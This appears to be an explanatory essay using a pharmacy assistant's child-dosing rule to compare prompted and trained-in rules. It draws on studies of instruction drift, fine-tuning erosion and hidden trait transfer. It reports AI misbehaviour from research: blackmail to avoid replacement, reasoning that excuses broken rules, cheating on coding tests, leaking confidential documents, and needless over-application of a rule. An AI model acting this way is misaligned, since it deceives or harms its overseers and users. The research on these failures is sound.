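Repeating the instruction after a slip helps. When Robinette and colleagues repeated it in the user's next message, which added about 30 tokens, Gemma2 27B followed it 76% to 79% of the time at every conversation length. They also tried separating the model's attention to the instruction from its attention to everything else, then combining the two with a fixed weight of 0.6 on the instruction. This raised Gemma2 27B's average from 46% to 83% but lowered Gemma 7B's from 57% to 41%, mainly because the smaller model began giving non-answers. Operators who use a commercial model through an API can't use this method because they can't change the model's attention.

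Zhu and Yuan recovered up to 24.4 points by restating the rule. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed the same instruction 26% of the time when it appeared only in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated it. However, what the instruction asked for mattered about four times as much as where it appeared.

But a reminder wears off quickly. Leins and colleagues inserted each reminder for only one reply. The student's score barely changed across stretches that contained a reminder and fell by about five points across stretches without one, though the stretches without one include the steep early fall. Over the later part of the conversation, a two-sentence reminder slowed the decline by 22% to 27%, and repeating the whole description slowed it by 35% to 38%.

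In the best method, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a correction for whatever had changed. This slowed the decline by 87% but didn't stop it. The same questionnaire guided the corrections and scored the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to that questionnaire. For the pharmacy, the simplest version would be a few lines of software that add line 17 after any message that mentions a child and a medicine.

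None of these long-conversation tests included a model with the rule trained in. Training should remove one cause of drift, since there's no text at the top of the conversation for the model to neglect. It may not remove the other, because a trained model also continues from its own earlier replies. Training can at least target the problem directly. Leins and colleagues cite work by Abdulhai and others in which rewarding models for staying consistent over many turns cut their inconsistency by more than 55%.

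### New tasks and new sessions

A rule kept as text affects the model only when software includes it in the prompt. In a new conversation, the software loads the list again and the drift starts from zero. But a new service may lack the list. Suppose the chain adds a text-message line, and whoever sets it up copies an old system prompt that doesn't have the rules. When a mother texts to ask how much ibuprofen to give her son, the assistant gives her a dose.

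If line 17 had been trained into the weights, the assistant would probably have asked how much he weighed, because the rule would be present wherever the model was used. But suppose the chain also gives the assistant to its own pharmacists, and one of them asks how many milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram a child can have. The trained assistant asks what the child weighs, even though the pharmacist wants the figure per kilogram and isn't asking about a particular child. Following a rule in a situation it doesn't cover is called *over-application*.

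Small rates of over-application add up because most calls aren't about doses. Suppose the chain handles a million calls a day and 2% of them ask for a child's dose. If the trained assistant fails to apply the rule in a fifth of those, it makes 4,000 mistakes a day. If it asks for a weight in just 1% of the other calls, it asks 9,800 needless questions. A needless question is much less serious than a wrong dose, so the chain might accept that trade, but it should do so knowingly. At that 1% rate, a test with 100 unrelated questions would show no needless requests for a weight about 37% of the time.

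Retention rates give a rough measure of this kind of damage. Maiya and colleagues offer a cleaner example from the three small open models they trained. Their "misaligned" constitution has the model give plausible advice that quietly misleads people. They then gave the trained models standard multiple-choice tests that didn't involve giving advice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

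| Model | Before training | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

The misaligned Llama's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also dropped from 67.4% to 53.9%. Maiya and colleagues think the model may be following its constitution, since many of its training answers were subtly wrong. Either way, the effects of training on conversations carried over to exam questions.

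They conclude that the other personalities did no notable harm to general ability. That's mostly fair, but Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA (standard error 1.2) with both benign constitutions, "flourishing" (which puts humanity's good first) and "loving". The same model gained more than ten points on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The benign constitutions don't mention either skill, so it's hard to predict from a rule's wording what else will change.

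Training also affects traits that the constitutions don't describe. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model two traits, chosen at random from about 150, and told it to adopt one without saying which it had chosen. A judge model inferred the choice from the model's replies to ordinary requests. The researchers then ranked the traits using 25,000 of these choices. Training moved the traits that the constitution asked for up the ranking and moved their opposites down, though the constitution didn't mention them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

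This is welcome for a personality, because nobody can list every situation in which a loving assistant should be loving. But line 17 covers a definite set of cases, and the chain would want the assistant to apply it only to those.

### Users who push back

A parent who wants a number can simply insist. Maiya and colleagues tested something similar on their 11 personalities, with four ways of producing each one:

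- A system prompt contained the constitution.
- *Activation steering* added a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state as it ran, which pushed its replies towards the personality.
- Distillation stopped after the first stage of character training, on pairs of answers.
- Full character training added the second stage, on the model's own reflections.

The researchers then took 500 ordinary requests and appended an instruction to stop role-playing, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They used eight of these instructions in turn. A small language model trained to recognise the personalities classified each reply as one of the 11. The researchers scored these classifications with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications.

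Personalities set by system prompts broke most easily, and the models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up much better on Llama and Gemma but did poorly on Qwen. Training gave the highest scores on average, and the full method beat distillation alone.

The test favours training because five of the eight instructions tell the model to be natural, normal or true to itself. If the personality comes from a system prompt, those instructions tell the model to drop it. After training, the personality is the model's normal behaviour, so a sarcastic model that stays sarcastic is arguably following the instruction. The other three instructions ask for a neutral tone or the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which some users will want. A model that stays sarcastic after one of these is over-applying its training. The researchers averaged the results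 over all eight instructions, so we can't separate over-applied training from following the instruction.

A second test involved no argument at all. The original model answered a request in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the next reply. The classifier's F1 scores for that second reply were:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
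| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring drift in a trained model. After one reply out of character, the distilled models often returned to their old voice, much as Gemma2 27B did after a single bad reply. The second stage of training fixed most of this. The test had no prompted model for comparison and covered only two turns, so it doesn't show how either kind of model would behave at turn 50.

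Stronger models may follow a prompted rule better under pressure than these three, which all have fewer than ten billion parameters. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), users pressed a model over several turns while it developed ideas under a fixed set of constraints. The share of conversations in which Gemini Flash-Lite fell short of the constraints rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second and 87% by the fifth. For GPT-5.4, the share never rose above 21%. Both models could still state the constraints correctly. Most of Flash-Lite's decline came with the second message, so a pharmacy can test for this with short conversations.

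It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a safety rule. A personality is easier to train in than a rule like line 17, and a classifier can spot it easily because it shows in almost every sentence. When someone asked the trained Llama models where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, poetic and loving versions all declined, each in its own voice. Training had changed how they refused but not whether they did. Line 17 concerns what the assistant does at one moment in a few conversations, and the assistant's tone would not reveal that it had skipped the question.

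The assistant also needs to meet a higher standard than a sarcasm detector. An F1 score of 0.95 is excellent for detecting sarcasm, but an assistant that gave in to one insistent parent in twenty would be dangerous. Persistence is a drawback when the learned rule is wrong. If the assistant learned to ask for the parent's weight instead of the child's, persistence could make that mistake harder to correct with a line in the prompt.

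The pharmacy would have to write its own pressure test, in which parents say that the child is screaming, that they're nurses, or that the assistant gave them a number last week. The test should also include parents who comply. If a father replies "14 kilos, she's three, now tell me", he has given everything line 17 requires, and the assistant fails if it asks him again.

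## Does the behaviour survive further training?

A deployed assistant rarely keeps the same weights for long. The pharmacy chain may fine-tune it on the new loyalty scheme, train in a forty-first rule, or start rewarding conversations that customers rate highly. If line 17 is in the system prompt, its wording stays the same, but the retrained model may follow it less well. If line 17 has been trained into the weights, later training can change the behaviour directly.

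The effect depends on what the later training rewards. Training on loyalty cards is unrelated to children's doses, so any damage to the dosing behaviour would be accidental. New rules have to work alongside the old ones in the same model. Training on customer ratings is more dangerous, because a parent may give five stars for an immediate dose but fewer if they have to weigh the child first. The company would then be unintentionally training its assistant to break line 17.

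### Unrelated training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken behaviour that nobody meant to change. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews several studies in which fine-tuning on benign examples made models less safe. The choice of examples matters. He et al. (2024) degraded safety by fine-tuning on benign examples selected because they resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in how they would change its weights.

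*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects some proposed explanations for why further training can weaken safety behaviour. One is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, so anything that changes how answers begin can undo it. Line 17 could be vulnerable because it requires the assistant to open with a question. If every loyalty-scheme example opens with a direct answer, the model might start answering questions about doses directly too. Another explanation is that the behaviour depends on a small share of the weights. A third is that models drift back towards their original training text, which is far larger than the safety data. Fine-tuning can also make a prompted model worse at obeying its rule list, because obeying the list depends on its training in following instructions.

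The order of training also matters. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training a trait into a model and using ordinary examples to protect its other abilities. When the ordinary examples were included from the start, the model kept both the trait and its score on a hard science test. When they came only after the trait training, the science score recovered but the trait faded. The second result came from a separate, earlier run, so only its direction is reliable. Continuing to train the same LoRA adapter also eroded the trait more than merging the adapter into the model and training a new one, at least at the low learning rates tested. The pharmacy could take both precautions by mixing dose questions into its loyalty-scheme data and merging its existing adapter before training a new one.

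Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested something closer to a rule list. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on a constitution with five rules: never cheat on an evaluation, be honest, don't help anyone cause serious harm, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses, such as mild cheddar and Colby, to six others, such as Roquefort and Stilton. The model had no such loyalty to America or to cheddar beforehand, so those two rules show clearly whether the training worked. It had three stages:

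1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on documents, written by a Claude model, that described the rules in various settings.
2. They fine-tuned it by context distillation, using only answers that followed the constitution.
3. In 60 steps of reinforcement learning, a judge model scored new answers against the constitution.

Afterwards the models almost always picked the listed cheese and the American company. The researchers then trained two of them on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, where the rewards had nothing to do with America or honesty. One model's preference for American companies fell to 59.5% and the other's to 77.0%. On a test of lying, one went from 18.6% to 25.2% and the other from 18.2% to 22.7%. The researchers did only one bug-fixing run per model, so the smaller changes could be noise.

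The cheese rule lasted much better. After another harmless round of training, on everyday and borderline requests, the models still chose the listed cheese at least 90% of the time, while the preference for America ended between 19% and 89%. Khursheed and colleagues don't explain the difference. A list of twelve cheeses may simply leave less to interpretation than an instruction to favour a country. If so, line 17, with its definite trigger and question, might last fairly well. Whatever the reason, the pharmacy can't test one of its 40 rules after an update and assume that the others are intact.

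### Do written principles last?

Reports from Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about whether the behaviour survives further training. Both companies tried *midtraining*, in which a model trains on documents about good AI behaviour after its training on general text and before its final training as an assistant. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used documents about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, together with made-up stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. They then put a small Claude model through reinforcement learning, and the benefit lasted to the end.

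That later training used tasks aimed at making the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the right action, the second on documents in which the AI chooses the wrong one, and the third skipped this stage. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the first copy still scored best and the second worst. In realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same, and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, all three did.

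OpenAI describes the effects as tending to disappear after reasoning training. But the difference that remained was on questions close to the documents, so the model may never have applied the lessons to more distant situations. Oddly, the model trained on either set of documents, even the bad examples, behaved as well as the third copy or better in every conversation test. The researchers suggest that reading about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the model. The documents were stories and articles about invented situations, so training on them is very different from training a model to follow a particular rule.

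Khursheed and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and others that trained models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly break rules or underperform. The trained behaviour weakened only slightly when the models were then trained for general ability. To explain both Schoen's and Kutasov's results, Khursheed and colleagues suggest that later training does little to weaken a trained behaviour unless it rewards the opposite. The drop in the preference for America is an exception, and OpenAI's result may be another.

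### Adding rules one at a time

Adding a forty-first line to a rule list leaves the other 40 as they were, although a longer list is harder to follow in full. Adding a rule to the weights is less tidy. Suppose the first update adds a small set of weights, *B₁A₁*, to one of the model's tables, and the second adds *B₂A₂*:

*W* = *W₀* + *B₁A₁* + *B₂A₂*

The company can freeze *B₁A₁* so that the second round of training doesn't change it. But the model always uses the sum of *B₁A₁* and *B₂A₂*, so if *B₂A₂* has the opposite effect on questions about children's medicines, it cancels part of the first rule even though *B₁A₁* is unchanged.

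Zhang and colleagues tested this with Cortex, their method for moving text into the feed-forward parts of a model. They gave Qwen2.5-14B 50 changed facts, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a small new set of weights and froze all the earlier weights. They couldn't go back to the texts of earlier facts, but they kept the practice questions the model had written about them. In a step called *replay*, the current model answered those old questions again before each update, and the new training included its answers.

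| | Structural | Synaptic |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation rate just after each fact's own update | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Consolidation rate after all 50 updates | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Retention rate after all 50 updates | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Direct questions answered correctly after all 50 | 95% | 96% |
| Reasoning questions answered correctly after all 50 | 49% | 31% |

The older editing methods did far worse. Most of them store a new fact by changing the weights of selected layers. The best, ROME, ended with a consolidation rate of 0.29, while WISE fell from 0.52 to 0.28. Several others lost little only because they had learned little. Four of the older methods also damaged the model's ability to finish an answer, with 86% to 91% of replies falling into repetition or running to the length limit, compared with under 1% for Cortex.

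Replay accounts for much of Cortex's success. With replay, both versions still correctly answered more than 96% of the direct and rephrased questions about the first 25 facts after 25 further updates. Without it, the Structural version answered 40.5% and the Synaptic version 8.0%, although both kept the earlier weights frozen. Replaying stored answers worked about as well as having the model write new ones. A company that plans to add rules over several years should therefore keep its practice questions so that it can replay them.

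Replay preserves earlier facts but doesn't make the model better at using them. Most of the usual gap between direct and reasoning questions was already there right after the model learned each fact. The 50 facts were also chosen to be compatible with one another, but a pharmacy's rules may conflict. For example, a new rule to keep replies to one sentence and avoid follow-up questions would conflict with line 17. Zhang and colleagues didn't run their personality instructions in sequence because those can conflict.

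Another concern is whether a model keeps following rules that it doesn't practise in further training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter for an AI that assigns crews to trading ships. A crew must have enough skill and fewer than three runs that week, and among those that qualify, the job goes to the crew with the fewest runs that year. The charter never mentions price. They trained a model on documents about the whole charter, then on examples of applying five of its seven clauses.

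The model learned those five clauses fully, but a model that had never seen the documents did too, so the examples were enough by themselves. For the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% on a smaller Gemma model. In a second experiment, with an invented version of the Python programming language, practising four rules made models of every size follow four unpractised rules less often than before. If the pharmacy trains in rule 41 by itself, its model may follow the other 40 less often, and the rules taught through description without worked answers are probably most at risk.

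### Rewarding the model for breaking a rule it can read

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to behave in ways that a later constitution would forbid. One experiment rewarded complying with harmful requests. Four others rewarded favouring one side of a choice, such as a smaller payment now over a larger one later, or a gamble over a safe option. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and was trained on the best and the worst. After each of ten rounds, they put a constitution requiring the opposite behaviour in the system prompt and gave the model new questions.

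The model followed the constitution less and less in all five experiments. It also spent more of its written reasoning on excuses. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, meaning reasoning that plays up the arguments for a conclusion already favoured and plays down the ones against. One model trained to take immediate rewards did so even though its constitution asked for the greatest long-term benefit, arguing that "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that writing a racist essay would anger people and so bring about social change.

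The prompt in the four choice experiments made excuses rather likely, because it asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the constitution. The model committed itself first and then had to reconcile its choice with the rules. With a stricter prompt that simply told the model to follow the constitution, compliance was higher on average but still declined over the rounds of training in most of the experiments.

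Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, with about 60 test questions, so a score near 50% could be off by six or seven points by chance. A steady fall in all five experiments is harder to explain that way. The bigger doubt is whether the training was realistic, because every example rewarded the forbidden behaviour, and Howe and Carroll themselves ask whether rewarding it in 5% of examples would have done similar damage. For a rule list, the main lesson is that the behaviour can change even if the text doesn't. Line 17 could stay unchanged in the pharmacy's system prompt while training on customer ratings led the assistant to explain why the rule didn't apply that day.

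### Rewarding the model for breaking a rule it has learned

Khursheed and colleagues ran a similar test on rules in the weights. They rewarded their constitution-trained models for answering harmful requests in one particular style and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. They then gave the models new requests in that style, and a judge model decided which answers were seriously harmful. They put the original GPT-OSS-20B, without the constitution training, through the same process. The table gives the share of requests that received a harmful answer.

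| Model | Halfway (60 steps) | End (120 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82% | 92% |
| Constitution trained in | 60% | 85–91% |
| Constitution without the harm rule trained in | 59% | not tested |
| Original model, constitution rewarded on other requests | 67% | not tested |
| Constitution trained in and still rewarded on other requests | 16–32% | 57–73% |

Training on the constitution slowed the damage but barely reduced the final amount. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution on all other requests slowed it much more, though the damage was still increasing when training stopped. The models kept refusing plain requests throughout, so a safety test that used only plain requests would have missed the damage.

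The third row is the strongest evidence against the idea that a specific rule protects a specific behaviour. A constitution with no rule against harm slowed the training just as much as one with it. This is probably because reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already gives occasionally. Before this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests, while both constitution models did so for less than 1%, so there were fewer harmful answers for the training to strengthen.

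The constitution-trained models retained their rules. By the end, 92% of their harmful answers came after reasoning that argued the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model, which more often gave no justification. One model concluded that a request concerned crime but not violence, and answered it. Howe and Carroll saw much the same with a rule in the prompt, so moving a rule into the weights doesn't prevent this kind of failure. These arguments may not have caused the harmful answers, though, since the original model ended up giving harmful answers at nearly the same rate, mostly without such arguments.

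After 60 steps of the bad training, the researchers put the constitution back in the prompt, with an instruction to consider it while reasoning. The rate of harmful answers fell in all 12 of the models they tried this on, but most of the effect of the bad training remained. They also wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning themselves. A sentence about checking the request against its constitution lowered the rate by about 11 percentage points compared with a neutral one. Having line 17 in the prompt as well as the weights might therefore help a little, but the pharmacy shouldn't expect the prompt to correct a model whose rewards have taught it to ignore the rule.

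The models were trained on different versions of the constitution, which had the same rules but gave different reasons for them. One version gave no reason, another said the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived everything else from loyalty to America. The version used made little difference to how quickly the models began breaking the rules or the excuses they gave. Each constitution had only one training run, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Kutasov and colleagues had better results from teaching reasons, but on a different problem. Training on examples of good conduct cut misbehaviour in their tests from 22% to 15%, and examples in which the model also explained its values cut it to about 3%. Reasons seem to help a model apply a rule in new situations, but this doesn't show that they help it keep following the rule when it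 is rewarded for breaking it.

The second kind of bad training rewarded cheating on programming tasks, such as passing the tests without solving the problem. On a set of tasks that can't be passed honestly, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The two constitution-trained models in this experiment also learned to cheat, one reaching 52% and the other 13%, but repeat runs varied so much that the researchers don't treat this as a real difference between them. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the training text, didn't reduce cheating on these tasks. Some of those questions were about not gaming a measure, but they were short chats, while the cheating happened in long programming sessions.

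### What survived

The constitution still had some influence on behaviour that the further training did not reward. After learning to cheat at programming, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses words like "grateful". After learning to answer harmful requests, they lied barely more than before, while the original model's lying increased. The preference for cheddar also mostly survived.

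Behaviour that the training did not reward also got worse. When the models acted as agents in made-up companies, those trained to answer harmful requests did something seriously wrong more often, such as leaking confidential documents, whether or not they had also been trained on the constitution. Khursheed and colleagues used one fairly small model and deliberately crude training, in which half of the requests carried the style that unlocked the harmful answers. A real company's rewards would be subtler, so they might do less damage, or the damage might take longer to appear.

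*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. The researchers rewarded a model for beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. They also fine-tuned a copy that had skipped the first stage. Both got worse at health questions, but on broader tests of good behaviour the model with the beneficial traits declined far less than the copy, which got much worse. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. If it holds up, a general disposition may limit how far bad training spreads, while doing less to protect the behaviour that the training directly targets, which for the pharmacy would be line 17.

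### How little it takes

Baines and colleagues found that a small amount of conflicting data can largely undo a trained behaviour. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about the shipping charter, then on 8,192 example assignments in which the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. On later assignments where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, the model still chose it 90% of the time. They then repeated the second stage after changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew was chosen over the one the charter required. The resulting model followed the charter 13% of the time, and did so less often the more it cost. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, but 46% of the time when 2% of its examples favoured the charter.

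The 2% understates how much evidence the model had for dropping the charter, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives and gave no reason to prefer either. Every example that distinguished them favoured price. A few bad examples might do less harm in ordinary data, where there may be many good ones, but both motives still weakened when each side had 10% of the examples.

The model trained with the conflicting examples could still recall the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as readily as the model trained without them. Training with rewards weakened the charter's effect even without conflicting examples. In a test on a Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after training on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignments. Some of the models trained with rewards quoted the charter in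 their reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them. They ran most experiments only once, and choosing crews for imaginary ships is a simple task, but the main result held across three models of different sizes.

The pharmacy's loyalty-scheme data could easily contain this kind of conflict. Suppose it fine-tunes on 2,000 old conversations, and in 40 of them a customer with a loyalty question also asked about a child's medicine and got a dose without being asked for the child's weight. Those 40 are only 2% of the data, but if no other conversation involves a child's dose, every relevant example breaks line 17. Before training, the company can find and rewrite these replies or add correct ones. It can then repeat its test with parents who ask for a dose before it releases the new version.

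## What can a person read and check in each case?

Suppose a father gives his son too much paracetamol after talking to a pharmacy's AI assistant, and a regulator investigates. She will want to know what rules the company set, whether the assistant usually follows them, and whether a given rule influenced this reply. If the rules are in the system prompt, she can read them, but she needs tests to answer the other two questions.

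If the company trained the rules into the weights, she can still read the original list, which records what the company trained for. But the model is billions of numbers, and she can't point to the ones that hold line 17. Yuan and colleagues argue for keeping lessons in a text file partly because knowledge in a model's weights is hard to inspect or correct after training.

### Reading the prompt

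Operators can read their own system prompts, but customers often can't. xAI is an exception and has published the instructions for its chatbot, Grok. Czopek (2025) used these in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* to report that xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" shortly before Grok posted antisemitic comments.

xAI's own explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, blames three other lines, which the company found through experiments on the prompt. One tells Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The other two look harmless. They ask it to reflect the tone of the post it is answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. A careful reviewer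 could easily have approved both.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the lines were also old, that an update had restored them by mistake, and that they were live for 16 hours. The pharmacy should therefore save the full prompt that its software sends with each conversation. Otherwise, the regulator can read line 17 in the company's file and still not know whether it was in the assistant's prompt that evening.

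### Deleting line 17

The most direct way to find out what a line does is to delete it and run the same question again. Suppose the pharmacy sends the father's message 100 times with the full list and 100 times without line 17. The assistant asks for the boy's weight 80 times with the line and 20 times without it. At least 60 of the 80 good replies depended on the line, but the test can't show which ones.

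A company that runs its own model can measure how a line in the prompt affects a particular reply, because it can read the probabilities directly. If "How much does he weigh?" has a probability of 0.5 with line 17 in the prompt and 0.1 without it, the line made that reply five times as likely. Companies that use a commercial model through an API often can't read these probabilities and have to rely on repeated runs.

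A model's scores vary between runs even when nothing changes. Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna twice on the same 134 household games, with no added skill, and its average score of 55.2 had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. Running a question once with the line and once without it therefore proves very little. Testing every line also produces false positives. If the pharmacy deletes each of its 40 lines in turn and uses the usual 5% significance threshold, about two lines will appear to matter even if none of them do.

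Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case in which engineers tested a system prompt by deleting lines from it. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that limited final answers to 100 words and the text between tool calls to 25. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. Deleting a line reveals only the effects that the tests can measure, and Anthropic's tests before release had missed this one.

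The line also caused damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. The pharmacy could have the opposite problem, where one rule hides the effect of deleting another. Suppose line 23 requires the assistant to find out who will take a medicine before discussing amounts. Deleting either line might change nothing, because the other still prompts a question, and the company could wrongly conclude that it needs neither. To find such cases, it would have to delete lines in pairs, and 40 lines make 780 pairs. Testing each pair with 900 conversations would take 702,000 conversations, compared with 36,900 for testing the full list and each deletion of one line.

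Some behaviour doesn't come from any particular line of the prompt. In July 2025, people noticed that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Elon Musk had said. According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that it should look for xAI's view because xAI had made it. Deleting lines from the prompt one at a time probably wouldn't have revealed this cause.

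Here the model's reasoning seems to have revealed the cause, but the reasons a model states aren't always the real ones. The experiments with further training showed that models can argue at length that a rule doesn't apply, but that a model that offers no such argument breaks the rule almost as often. If the pharmacy's assistant says it needs the boy's weight because of company policy, but asks just as often after the company deletes line 17, the policy wasn't what made it ask.

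### Training from text that people can read

A person can't delete a line from the weights, but training from written rules arguably still leaves people something to review. In reinforcement learning, a model may learn to cheat if the program that scores its answers is wrong, and nobody can see this from the scores. Alternatively, software can first try many versions of a piece of advice and keep the ones that help most on the task. People then read these and edit or reject them before on-policy distillation trains the model to behave as if it had the advice.

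When a written rule is trained into the weights, its text gives a fair idea of what the change will do. Supporters of this approach expect to need many rules, because different kinds of task call for different advice, so they don't leave them all in the prompt.

The argument is strongest when the teacher and the student start as the same model. Their outputs would be identical without the advice, so the advice is responsible for everything that changes. But a text can cause changes that it doesn't mention. It can also be readable but hard to judge. For example, one cheatsheet written for a contest about algebraic laws has dozens of coded conditions, such as how often a variable appears and on which side, and few readers could tell whether they are true.

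### Traits that the text leaves out

*Subliminal learning* is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through training data that doesn't mention the trait. Cloud and others discovered it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output containing anything else, then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction about cats. The student then chose cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

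A reviewer who read the 10,000 lists would find only numbers, but one who read the teacher's prompt would immediately see that it mentions cats. So this experiment partly supports the case for readable advice. The pharmacy only has to keep the teacher's full prompt along with its answers.

That record doesn't help when the trait is in the teacher's weights. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on the same 22 short scenarios, one to accept a risk of harm to people when it got the job done and the other to avoid it. Both versions then answered ordinary science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both had answered correctly. The answers contained no harmful requests and no refusals. They fine-tuned three smaller models on these answers, one from the Qwen family and two from other families, then tested how often these students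 avoided harming people in simulated management decisions. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions avoided.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, cautious teacher | Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting teacher | Granite-4.1-8B, cautious teacher | Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the teacher's answers | 58.7 | 31.0 | 51.5 | 28.1 |
| On the same answers, skipping words where the teachers differ | 51.3 | 31.7 | 46.3 | 36.8 |
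| On the student's own answers, scored by the teacher | 35.8 | 28.4 | 42.5 | 33.4 |

The second row leaves out the roughly 2% of the text where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These are often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather", which a pharmacist wouldn't notice. Leaving them out narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and having another model rewrite the answers didn't remove it either. The third row matters most for the argument about readable advice because it uses on-policy training. The teacher wrote no text, but its attitude still came through in the scores it gave.

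The effect was weaker with teachers built from a Mistral model, and Granite students barely differed whichever version taught them. Tang and Yen had also trained the attitudes in deliberately. Still, the usual safety tests wouldn't have exposed the bad teacher. On one test it complied with 5.5% of harmful requests, against 4.5% before, a difference that could easily be chance. If the pharmacy buys training answers from a stronger outside model, its own rule list will include only part of what the assistant might learn.

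Researchers disagree about how easily subliminal learning happens. Nief and colleagues found that it faded when the LoRA adapter was very small or very large and disappeared when they trained all the weights. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply from July 2026, found it at every adapter size and in full fine-tuning, with an adjusted learning rate and more data, up to a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples 40 times worked less well than two passes through about 26,000 different ones. On the number task, a dataset the size of the pharmacy's 2,000 conversations would probably be too small. But the reply also reproduced the effect with ordinary pairs of answers, using a model to score how strongly a hidden instruction would favour one answer over the other and training on the top 5%. A company that lets a model choose its training examples could pass on a preference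 the same way.

The range of instructions that can transfer also seems limited. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that an instruction transfers only if activation steering, described earlier, can produce roughly the same effect. Steering is better suited to producing a general liking or attitude than a rule like line 17, which applies only in certain conversations.

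Even when people can see what the data teaches, they can't tell how far the lesson will spread. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) summarise work by Betley and others in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also changed on tasks unrelated to code. Nief and colleagues describe such models as broadly misaligned. The spread can also be uneven. In Tang and Yen's work, the 22 scenarios cut the harm-accepting teacher's avoidance of harm from 50.6% to 24.9% across a whole benchmark, while its refusals stayed about the same. In the pharmacy's 2,000 rewritten replies, the assistant always holds back a number until the customer answers a question. This might teach it to hold back numbers in general, and nobody could tell that from reading line 17.

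### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Most tests for a hidden trait need somebody to guess what it is first. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, avoid this by looking for it in the weights. The teacher writes several sets of training data on unrelated subjects. The developer trains a separate copy of the original model on each set and records how its weights changed. The useful skills differ from one set to the next, but a hidden trait should appear in every change to about the same extent. The estimate of the trait's direction is proportional to

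*S*⁻¹*Δ̄*

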